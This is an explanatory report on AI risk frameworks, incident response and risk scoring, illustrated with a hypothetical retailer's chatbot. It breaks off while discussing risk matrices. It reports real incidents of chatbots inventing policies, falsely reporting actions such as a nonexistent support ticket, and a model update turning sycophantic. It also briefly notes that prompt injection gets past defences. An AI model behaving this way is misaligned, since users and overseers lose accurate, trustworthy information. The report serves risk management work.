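# AI risk management frameworks and incident response plans for AI products

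## Risks, controls and failures in AI products

AI risk management means finding out how an AI system could cause harm, making that harm less likely or less severe, and preparing to respond if it happens. Organisations do this partly because regulators, customers and insurers ask for it, and partly because AI systems have failed many times. The best-known catalogue of these failures is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection that accepts submissions from anyone. McGregor (2026), the database's director, reported in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that it held 6,173 reports in May 2026. Several reports can describe the same incident. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, counted more than 1,200 incidents in the database in October 2025, 279 of them new that year.

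### A retailer's assistant and the basic terms

A hypothetical retailer puts a customer service assistant on its website. The assistant runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies, rented from a supplier. The retailer's staff wrote the assistant's instructions and connected it to the order and payment systems. It handles 100,000 conversations a month, answers questions about prices, deliveries and returns, and can issue refunds without human approval.

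The supplier is the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own activities. One company can hold both roles. Hoffmann notes that OpenAI does, since it both develops ChatGPT and offers it to the public. The retailer would also become a provider if it sold its finished assistant to other shops under its own name.

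Harm is a loss or injury, such as a customer never getting a refund or a stranger seeing their home address. A hazard is a feature of a system or its use that could lead to harm. An AI assistant's ability to issue refunds is a hazard even when every refund is correct. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, so a rare mistake that empties a customer's account may deserve more attention than a common one that costs a few pence.

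A control is any technical or organisational measure taken to lower a risk. The retailer might cap the size of automatic refunds, or have a second program check each reply against the returns policy. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. Suppose the assistant misstates the returns policy in one conversation in 1,000, or 100 times a month. If the checking program catches 90 of those mistakes, the residual risk is the ten that still reach customers each month, weighted by the harm each one does. The checker will probably also create a new problem by blocking some correct replies.

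An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when a clerk notices a mistaken refund and stops it before the money leaves. People in the field use these terms differently. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, an intergovernmental body, reserves "AI incident" for actual harm and uses "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which includes most near misses. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a set of slides from the US technology investor In-Q-Tel, also counts potential harm as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025, and reporting laws add their own definitions.

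The retailer's assistant has these main hazards:

- It can give a wrong price or policy, and the customer may act on it.
- It can pay refunds that the retailer does not owe, or refuse ones that it does.
- It can report an action, such as passing a complaint to staff, that never took place.
- It can serve some groups of customers worse than others.
- It can reveal one customer's details to another.
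- Customers can steer it into tasks outside its job, or into paying them.
- Its behaviour can change when the supplier or the retailer alters something.

Several of these have happened at real companies. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a discounted bereavement fare up to 90 days after flying, and a tribunal found the airline liable, as *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts. Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, describes an email from the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap that mistakenly gave a customer the new price as $69.50 for 24 rolls instead of 48. When the customer queried it, the company's AI agent confirmed the error. Meta's support assistant gave a Facebook user a case number for a ticket that did not exist. The restaurant chain Chipotle's agent answered coding questions. The deployer tends to be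 held responsible for such errors. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay for answers that their chatbots invented.

### How AI failures differ from software failures

Failures in language models are harder to reproduce and correct than those in ordinary software. When ordinary software fails, engineers can often repeat the failure by giving it the same input, then find the line of code to correct.

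A model writes its reply in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software uses those probabilities to draw one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same question should always produce the same reply, but in practice it often does not. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports a test in which an open model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

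The cause is that servers process requests in batches, whose size varies with traffic. Batch size affects the order in which the chips add up long lists of rounded numbers, and a different order gives slightly different totals. Occasionally the difference changes which token the model chooses. A user's reply therefore depends slightly on how many other people are sending requests at that moment. Engineers can remove the effect by modifying the software. Thinking Machines did this and got 1,000 identical replies, but in a speed test on a smaller model the work took 42 seconds instead of 26. A retailer that rents its model cannot control this, and some models do not even let it set the temperature.

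Overall quality can still be steady. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 on the same task three times, and the success rate stayed close to 96%. But a steady average doesn't help the customer who gets a bad reply, and rare bad replies are hard to find in advance. In the earlier example of an error that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, a tester who tries the relevant question 100 times has a chance of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, of seeing it. For a 95% chance, the tester needs roughly 3,000 tries, while the retailer's customers have that many conversations in a day.

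Differences in how customers phrase their requests also add variation. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that gpt-4o-mini gave an average of 0.24 distinct replies per run when the same input was repeated exactly at temperature zero. The average rose to 0.57 when the input was reworded.

A supplier can also change an AI product overnight. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the company could see that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began a full rollback on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in automated tests and a small user trial, though some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. The company had not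 proactively announced the change because it expected the effect to be subtle.

That was a consumer product. A closer parallel for the retailer is a series of faults in August and September 2025 at Anthropic, which sells other businesses access to its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, one fault began on 5 August, sending about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. A routine change to how the company distributed traffic made the fault much worse, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% through Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% through Google's, so two retailers with identical assistants could have been affected very differently depending on which service they used.

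Companies that deploy AI products can also cause failures through their own changes. The parcel company DPD blamed a chatbot failure in January 2024 on "a system update yesterday", as TweakTown reported. Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, started talking to shoppers about its mother after the company tried to make it more personable. The University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) treats the episode as a warning about accountability. Even a one-sentence change can cause problems. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to its programming tool Claude Code to keep replies short. Weeks of internal testing had found no problems, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction after four days, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

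An assistant can also get worse without being changed, because its data become outdated. *AI incident response plans*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls this model decay and gives the example of a system trained on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic. A new returns policy would be enough to make the retailer's assistant out of date.

Some faults are visible only across many conversations. Suppose the assistant refuses 12% of refund requests from customers who write fluent English and 18% from those who do not. Each refusal comes with a plausible reason, and a supervisor who reads twenty of them will find nothing odd. A standard statistical test would need roughly 550 requests from each group to detect a gap of that size four times out of five, and someone must first think to sort the requests by the customer's fluency. Hoffmann describes a case in which nobody looked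 at the totals. The testing company ETS used voice recognition software to detect cheating in an English exam for immigrants to the United Kingdom. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings, a rate that should have stopped the process in its first week. Instead, staff reviewed the recordings case by case, and two of them had to agree before ETS called a result invalid. They declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas based on those decisions.

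Even when people know that something is wrong, finding the cause can take weeks, as Brennen warns. In the 2025 episode, users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from ordinary ones and opened its investigation only late in the month. One of the bugs appeared or disappeared depending on whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. A retailer that uses a model made by another company and sees only its replies is unlikely to be faster. Sometimes an organisation does not find the fault on its own. In Arkansas, an algorithm that set home-care hours for disabled people miscalculated them for more than 19% of those in the programme. People complained, but according to Hoffmann neither the agency nor its vendor found the error until a lawsuit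 forced them to inspect the software.

### Failures without an attacker

Many companies already have a plan for computer emergencies, but it usually comes from information security and deals with break-ins and data leaks, so it covers only some AI incidents. In 2021, In-Q-Tel and the law firm BNH.AI reviewed 169 AI incidents that the press had reported between 1988 and 2021. Brennen reports that 95% of them involved no attacker. The unintentional failures on In-Q-Tel's list include unauthorised decisions, discrimination, user error and data that no longer matched reality.

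The figure predates ChatGPT and the spread of cheap tools for faking images and voices, and newer counts differ. MIT's *Incident overview*, which uses a language model to sort the reports in the AI Incident Database, tags about half of them as intentional. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. An incident can be intentional without being an attack on an AI system, as when a fraudster clones a voice to rob a pensioner. McGregor distinguishes security incidents, where the AI system is the target, from misuse and accidents. In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 to plain AI failure, more than to any other cause, and found that most of the recorded attacks on AI systems took place in experiments and harmed nobody.

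All these counts depend on what journalists chose to report, so none of them measures a particular company's risk. They do suggest that a company running an AI product should expect a good share of its incidents to involve no intruder. When the retailer's assistant invents a refund policy, the security team has no attacker to lock out and no stolen password to reset. No alarm goes off, because every login is genuine and every server is up. There may be no patch either, since the fault can be in the model's learned behaviour. The company still needs a security plan, because if the assistant can pay out money, people will try to talk it into doing so. But it also needs a plan for failures that involve no attacker.

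### Framework, audit and response plan

Organisations manage these risks with risk frameworks, audits and incident response plans. An AI risk framework is a published set of practices or requirements for managing risk. The retailer should, for example, put a named person in charge of the refund risk and measure how often the assistant gets refunds wrong. In an audit, someone with a defined degree of independence asks for those measurements and the evidence behind them, to check whether the retailer does manage the risk. An incident response plan sets out in advance who may switch the assistant off, who calls the supplier and who writes to the customers when risk management fails. Having one of these does not guarantee the others. A retailer can adopt a respected framework and pass its audit, then find months later, on a Saturday night, that nobody on duty has the authority to turn the assistant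 off.

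## What the main AI risk frameworks require

The retailer can choose among several published frameworks, though the law may require it to follow one, depending on what its assistant does. There are four main kinds. A US government agency publishes free, voluntary guidance. International standards bodies sell a standard against which auditors can certify a company. The European Union has passed a law. The companies that build the most capable models have written their own policies, which address much more serious dangers than a wrong refund. Nearly all the requirements in these documents concern how an organisation handles risk, and very few limit how much harm its product may do.

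### The NIST framework

The best-known general framework is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a US government agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In a 2020 law, Congress directed NIST to write the framework. It is voluntary and written for organisations of any size in any sector. NIST does not inspect or certify organisations that adopt it.

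NIST's *AI RMF Core* groups the work under four headings, called functions:

- Govern covers the whole organisation: its policies, who is responsible for what, staff training, an inventory of AI systems, and plans for failures in systems bought from others.
- Map establishes what a particular system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. It should give the organisation enough information to decide whether to go ahead at all.
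- Measure means testing the system before release and regularly afterwards, and recording which risks nobody can measure.
- Manage means deciding which risks to deal with first, dealing with them, and preparing to respond when something fails.

The functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories: 19 subcategories under Govern, 18 under Map, 22 under Measure and 13 under Manage. Each subcategory describes a condition that should hold in the organisation. NIST warns that the subcategories are not a checklist, and users may apply all or only some of them. Three examples will show what they mean for the retailer.

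Map 1.5 reads, in full, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its aims. The retailer could document a tolerance of up to 20 misstatements of the returns policy reaching customers each month, or up to 200. NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance".

Measure 2.6 is one of the most demanding subcategories. Before launch, the organisation should demonstrate that the system is safe, that its residual risk is within the tolerance, and that it can fail safely when pushed beyond its knowledge limits. The retailer's assistant, with its checking program, lets through ten misstatements a month. That is within a tolerance of 20, but a competitor with a tolerance of five would have to hold back an identical assistant. The requirement to fail safely is harder to evade. If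 a customer asks about a product the assistant has no information about, it should pass the question to a clerk instead of guessing. The retailer can show that it does this only by testing it with many such questions.

Under Manage 2.4, an organisation needs a working way to override, disconnect or deactivate an AI system that departs from its intended use, with responsibilities "assigned and understood". Naming someone in a policy is of little use if that person doesn't know about it. But because organisations may choose which subcategories to apply, a retailer can adopt the framework without applying this one to its assistant.

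About half of the 72 subcategories involve documenting something, and some involve little else. Under Measure 2.11, an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. Suppose the retailer discovers that its assistant refuses more refund requests from customers who write poor English. Once the retailer has measured and recorded the gap, it has done what Measure 2.11 describes. It should then set priorities and plan responses under Manage, but NIST lists accepting a risk as a legitimate response, alongside reducing, avoiding or transferring it.

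NIST adapts this general text to particular technologies and sectors in documents called profiles. The profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, came out in July 2024. It contains 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and just over 200 suggested actions. Six of the risks bear directly on the retailer:

- confabulation, or confident false statements, which most people call hallucination
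- data privacy
- information security
- harmful bias and homogenisation
- human-AI configuration, which includes people trusting a system too much
- value chain and component integration, which covers faults in parts bought from others

The other six risks are information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene, degrading or abusive content; environmental impacts; intellectual property; and information integrity, which covers false and misleading content spread at scale. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a law firm's summary, puts weapons information and confabulation among the most significant. NIST accepts that much of the weapons information is already public, but worries that language models could help people without scientific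 training understand it. A retailer can do little about that risk but will have to deal with confabulation every day.

NIST is revising the framework. According to the online edition of NIST's *Executive Summary*, the White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In version 1.0, this most clearly affects Govern 3, on workforce diversity, and perhaps Measure 2.12, on the environmental impact of training models. NIST (2026) released a draft successor, *SI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, for public comment on 9 December 2026. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI. The emblem published with the draft still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, so the basic structure appears to be unchanged. Until NIST settles the final text, organisations can still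 adopt only version 1.0.

NIST is also planning a profile for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced the work on 7 April 2026 and invited operators to describe their uses of AI, their difficulties and their existing rules. The note imposes no requirements yet, but the intended profile would be more specific than the general framework. The note mentions deterministic behaviour (the same input always gives the same output), fail-safe operation, and systems that degrade gradually while alerting a human supervisor. A language model would struggle to behave deterministically unless engineers surrounded it with more predictable software.

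### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894

Some of the retailer's business customers or insurers may want independent evidence that it follows good practice. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can provide it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to direct and check its work. Many companies know the format from ISO/IEC 27001, the equivalent standard for information security. Adoption is voluntary, but an organisation that wants a certificate has to meet every requirement in the main text and have an outside body audit it.

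Those requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Clause 4 requires the retailer to decide which parts of its business and which AI systems the management system will cover. Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy and for assigning roles. Clause 6 covers most of the risk planning, and clause 7 covers resources, staff competence and documents. Clause 8 requires the retailer to carry out its plans, and to repeat its risk assessments at set intervals and whenever something significant changes. Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and regular management reviews. Clause 10 requires the retailer to correct each nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement, and to keep improving the system.

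Clause 6 requires the retailer to set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. The retailer then identifies risks, estimates their likelihood and consequences, and compares the results with its criteria. It selects controls for each risk that needs treatment, and a designated manager approves the plan and accepts the residual risk. The retailer must also assess how the system could affect individuals, groups and society, including through foreseeable misuse. This impact assessment is the part of the standard most likely to reveal the refusal gap, because the retailer has to consider effects on people outside the company as well as its own losses.

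Annex A of the standard is a reference list of 38 controls under nine objectives, which range from AI policies and data to suppliers and the information given to users. The retailer checks the controls it has chosen against this list to make sure it has missed nothing. It then writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It might exclude a control on preparing data because it trains no models. A good auditor could object that the assistant answers from a file of returns policies, so an outdated file would be a data problem.

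The standard's controls are brief. One requires a documented plan for telling users of the system about incidents. The standard sets no deadline for this, so a certified retailer could plan to tell customers within a day or within a month.

The scope chosen under clause 4 also affects what a certificate is worth. A retailer could have its recruitment software certified and leave out its customer service assistant. The certificate would state the scope, but a customer who sees a badge on the website probably won't look it up.

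ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risk, and organisations cannot be certified against it. It explains how to apply each step of ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, to AI. An organisation sets the context and its criteria, then identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks, while consulting the people affected, keeping records and reviewing the results. The guidance is most useful for identifying risks, because it lists possible sources: how complex the system's surroundings are, how far it acts without a human, how well anyone can explain its outputs, and whether its training data or hardware has problems. The retailer could use ISO/IEC 23894 to do the risk assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. Neither document gives a figure for acceptable risk.

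### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding, but its risk management duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These are systems for uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring, border control and some policing, and AI in products that already need safety approval under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. An assistant that answers questions about deliveries is in neither group. Customers must be able to tell they are dealing with a machine, but the retailer does not need the risk management system described below.

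That changes if the retailer lets the assistant decide which customers may pay in instalments. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is an Annex III use. By giving the assistant this new purpose, the retailer would legally become its provider and take on the provider duties in Articles 9, 17 and 72.

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs for the whole life of the AI system. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, such as staff treating the assistant's suggestion as final without reading the application. It must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those it cannot remove, and then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and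 probabilistic thresholds". The remaining risk, from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable".

The Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so the provider makes the initial judgment. Article 9 is stricter than the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 in one important way. Those allow the retailer to knowingly accept a risk because it would be expensive to fix, whereas Article 9 requires it to first reduce the risk as far as is technically feasible. Article 9 is also narrower, since it covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It plainly applies if the assistant unfairly turns down applicants from one ethnic group, but probably not if it quotes the wrong price for a kettle.

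Article 17 requires a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures under 13 headings. The headings include design, testing, data management, record-keeping, dealings with regulators, the reporting of serious incidents and a list of who is accountable for what. The system must include the provider's arrangements under Articles 9 and 72. Its requirements overlap heavily with ISO/IEC 42001, but an ISO certificate does not establish compliance with Article 17. The Act grants a legal presumption of compliance only to those who follow European standards written for the purpose and cited in the EU's Official Journal.

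Article 72 requires the provider to actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance after launch and throughout its lifetime, following a written plan, and to check from the results that the system still complies. The provider must also use the findings to update the risk assessment under Article 9. For the instalment assistant, the retailer could compare refusal rates across groups of applicants every month, since waiting for complaints would not be enough.

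For most Annex III uses, the provider checks its own compliance and signs a declaration. National authorities can investigate later, and breaches of these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Products under Annex I usually need the outside approval that existing product laws require.

None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in July 2026, postponed them. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, instead of 2 August 2026, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The delay is partly because technical standards were late. Without those standards, providers have little guidance on how much testing regulators will consider sufficient or how much residual risk they will accept. The Omnibus also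 extends the lighter quality management expectations that smaller firms already had to companies with fewer than 750 employees that stay under certain financial limits.

An Annex III system already on the market on 2 December 2027 is exempt from the duties unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although Orrick notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A retailer that launches its instalment assistant in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 9 for years. A substantial modification would end the exemption, and regulators will have to decide whether replacing the underlying model, which suppliers do often, counts as one.

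### Frontier safety frameworks

The retailer's supplier may also have a very different kind of framework, called a frontier safety framework. This is a leading AI developer's own policy for severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with one by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

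Most of these frameworks work in roughly the same way. The company picks a few kinds of catastrophe to which its models might contribute, typically biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development beyond human control. For each, it describes a capability threshold, an ability a model would need before the danger became serious. It tests new models for signs of that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it or, in some cases, before continuing development. These safeguards are measures against misuse, such as filters that block dangerous answers, and security to prevent theft of the model.

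Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a novice with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may then release it only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The higher "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development.

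Companies have acted on such thresholds. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put stronger protections on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. An ordinary company under commercial pressure might well treat an inconclusive test as a reason not to add protections.

Safeguards do not always work. Bengio and colleagues found that, in models released up to July 2025, attackers given ten attempts could get past defences against prompt injection (inputs crafted to make a model ignore its restrictions) about half the time. This is one reason developers use several layers of protection. The frameworks give little guidance on how strong those layers need to be, since phrases like "sufficiently minimise" leave the judgement to the company.

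The developer sets the thresholds, usually runs the tests, interprets the results and can amend the framework. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Governments have begun to narrow this freedom. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but still lets them set the thresholds.

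### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Binding or voluntary | What it covers | Who checks | Limit on acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Voluntary | The organisation (Govern) and each AI system (Map, Measure, Manage) | Nobody, unless the user arranges it | None; the user sets its own |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, though a customer can demand it by contract | The organisation's management system, within a scope it chooses | An outside certification body | None; the organisation sets its own criteria |
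| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 17 and 72 | Binding on providers of high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Each high-risk system, and the provider's procedures | The provider for most Annex III uses, with public authorities able to investigate | No figure; risk must be reduced as far as feasible and the rest judged acceptable |
| Frontier safety frameworks | Voluntary in origin; California requires the largest developers to have one | Each of the developer's most capable models | Mainly the developer, sometimes with outside testers | Capability thresholds, which the developer sets |

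### Could a harmful assistant pass?

A process requirement prescribes activities, such as assessing a risk or keeping a record. An outcome requirement specifies a result, such as a maximum rate of wrong answers, and leaves the method open. The entries in the last column of the table fall somewhere between the two, because an organisation must meet a limit but has considerable influence over what that limit is.

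Suppose the retailer knows that its assistant misstates the returns policy and has a gap in its refusals. It decides that fixing either fault would cost too much, and launches the assistant.

The retailer can do this and still follow the NIST framework if it has measured both faults, set its tolerances above them and recorded its decision to accept the remaining risk. NIST says deployment should stop where risk is unacceptable. Its examples are severe harm that is already happening, significant harm that is imminent, and catastrophic risk, so unfairly refused refunds are very unlikely to qualify. The retailer could also obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate if its own risk criteria allow such risks and the right manager has signed off. Certification is easier for a company that promises less, because an auditor would object if the retailer had broken its own rules, for instance by promising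 equal treatment in its AI policy and then ignoring the gap.

Articles 9, 17 and 72 of the AI Act impose no requirements on the retailer's assistant. The supplier's frontier framework does not block its launch either, because the framework's thresholds concern weapons and cyberattacks, not errors such as misquoting a returns policy. The instalment version would be much harder to launch with a similar gap, because unequal refusals of credit can amount to discrimination. This is a matter of fundamental rights, and the retailer would have to reduce the risk as far as feasible, regardless of the cost-benefit analysis.

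The answer is yes in all four cases, though for the AI Act only because this assistant falls outside the duties. The retailer could still face consequences under consumer and equality law, which depend more on what happened to the customer. Process can matter there too. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A company with good testing records would have had more evidence of that care.

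These frameworks do not set limits, such as a maximum error rate. One difficulty with such limits is proving that a product meets them. Under a rule that an assistant may misstate the returns policy at most once in 10,000 conversations, the retailer's assistant, which does so ten times in 100,000, would be exactly at the limit. To show with 95% confidence that an assistant is below the limit, an inspector would need to see about 30,000 conversations in a row without that mistake. Even an assistant with a tenth of the permitted error rate would fail that test about one time in four. Someone would have to read all those conversations or trust another program to do it, and the evidence would be out of date as soon as the supplier changed the model.

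Defenders of general frameworks argue more broadly that no single limit could be right for every use. NIST describes acceptable risk as "highly contextual" and expects it to change as systems, policies and norms change. One mistake in 10,000 conversations may be tolerable when customers ask about returns, but not when they ask about the dose of a medicine. The right limit also depends on how well people do the same task. If the retailer's human clerks misstate the policy once in 500 calls, a strict limit on the assistant could leave customers worse informed than before. NIST lists the lack of such human baselines among the obstacles to measuring AI risk.

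On this view, the general framework provides the method and sector bodies set the limits. NIST tells organisations to follow their own sector's risk criteria where these exist. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, now supplies some of this detail in a framework for examiners to judge how banks use AI, including in customer service. The framework covers human control, outside vendors, testing and internal audit, and offers an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers. A bank with an assistant like the retailer's can expect an examiner to raise these subjects.

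The reply is a convincing argument against one number for all AI, but a weaker defence of having no number for a use as common and well understood as refunds. Where a sector has no criteria, NIST says only that organisations "should define reasonable risk tolerance". The retailer, which saves money on each wrongly refused refund, then decides how many are reasonable, and the customers who lose that money have no say. NIST acknowledges that residual risk falls on users and affected communities, and that the framework alone will not provide the right incentives.

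## How an AI risk is scored, treated and accepted

These frameworks all call for some form of risk assessment but largely leave the organisation to decide how to calculate the risk. Staff usually start by listing the system's hazards and the harms they could lead to. They then estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and compare the result with a limit. If a risk is over the limit, the organisation can avoid it by dropping the feature that creates it, reduce it with controls, or transfer the cost to someone else, usually an insurer. It can also accept the risk. It then records the decision, the residual risk and the name of whoever accepted it in a risk register, a running list of known risks.

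An organisation should decide what level of risk would be unacceptable before it looks at any risks, as Nexacu's *AI risk assessment template* instructs. If it scores the risks first, it will be tempted to set its limit just above whatever it found.

The retailer sets two limits on losses from its assistant. Routine errors must cost no more than £20,000 a year, and the yearly chance of any single loss above £2 million, which could close the business, must be no more than 1 in 1,000.

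### Two risks with the same expected loss

The assistant pays a refund that the retailer does not owe in 1 of every 2,000 conversations, and the average wrong refund is £80. With 100,000 conversations a month, that makes 600 wrong refunds a year, costing £48,000. The retailer's security staff also estimate a 1-in-100 chance each year that the assistant leaks a large number of customer records. They estimate that a leak would cost £5 million, including compensation and lost trade. Multiplying the probability by the cost gives an expected loss of £50,000 a year, which is the average yearly loss over very many years.

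The two figures are almost equal, but the risks would affect the retailer very differently. If the errors are independent, wrong refunds will cost between about £44,000 and £52,000 in 19 years out of 20, so the finance department can budget for them. The leak's £50,000 is an average over 99 years that cost nothing and one that costs £5 million.

For the refunds, the retailer can compare the price of a control with the money it saves. A program that checks each refund against the order record and stops three-quarters of the wrong ones would save £36,000 a year, so it is worth buying at £15,000 but not at £60,000. The remaining £12,000 in annual losses is within the limit for routine errors, and the retailer can accept it.

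The same arithmetic leads to a bad decision about the leak. A retailer relying on it would reject a £60,000 control that removed the risk completely, because the expected loss is only £50,000. Probe International's *Probability Times Consequence* (1986) uses life insurance to explain the problem. For someone with a 1-in-100 chance of dying this year, a $50,000 policy covers an expected loss of $500, and the insurer will charge more than that. People still buy the policy because they are not willing to leave their families poor. A retailer that could not survive a £5 million loss has a similar reason to pay more than the expected loss to prevent it.

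Before buying insurance, the company should ask why the assistant can open so many records. Insurance would cover some of the costs of a leak, but customers' addresses would still have been exposed. If the assistant could see only the logged-in customer's orders, a large leak would be much less likely.

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) avoids this loss of information by defining risk as a set of triplets, each containing a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The definition doesn't require multiplying likelihood by consequences. It also makes it natural to give one hazard several entries. For example, if an update from the supplier raised the rate of wrong refunds to 1 in 100, the retailer would lose £80,000 a month until somebody noticed. That scenario belongs on a separate line from the everyday errors, and it needs a different control, such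 as a daily ceiling on refunds above which a clerk takes over.

### Placing the two risks on a matrix

Many organisations rate likelihood and severity in words and look up the answer in a grid called a risk matrix. This one, for Australian government uses of AI, comes from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, with the retailer's two risks added:

| Severity | Rare | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Almost certain |
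|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Medium (data leak) | High | High | High | High |
| Major | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Moderate | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Minor | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Insignificant | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium (wrong refunds) |

Wrong refunds are almost certain, but each one is insignificant. The leak is rare but severe. Both risks are rated Medium, so the retailer can't tell from the rating that wrong refunds need a cheap checking program and the leak needs a change to what the assistant can access.

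The ratings are also easy to shift. Staff who considered the year's £48,000 instead of a single £80 refund might call the severity moderate, which makes the risk High. If they described a 1-in-100 chance as unlikely instead of rare, the leak would become High too. Numerical bands do not entirely solve this. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) describes the scale used for the UK's National Risk Register, on which one band runs from 0.2% to 1% and the next from 1% to 5%, so the leak's 1% chance falls exactly on the boundary. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the AI impact assessment tool* (2025) tells staff who are unsure to choose the higher rating. That is prudent for a single risk, but if staff are unsure about most risks, the register fills up with High ratings and no longer helps anyone set priorities.

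### Cox's critique and the reply

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) makes the best-known case against the method. One of its criticisms is that the cells are too coarse. If the "severe" category has no upper limit, a £5 million leak and a £500 million leak with the same likelihood get the same rating. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

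A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top rating for frequency. The small spills count as negligible in severity, so their overall risk is Medium, while the weekly spill's is High. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

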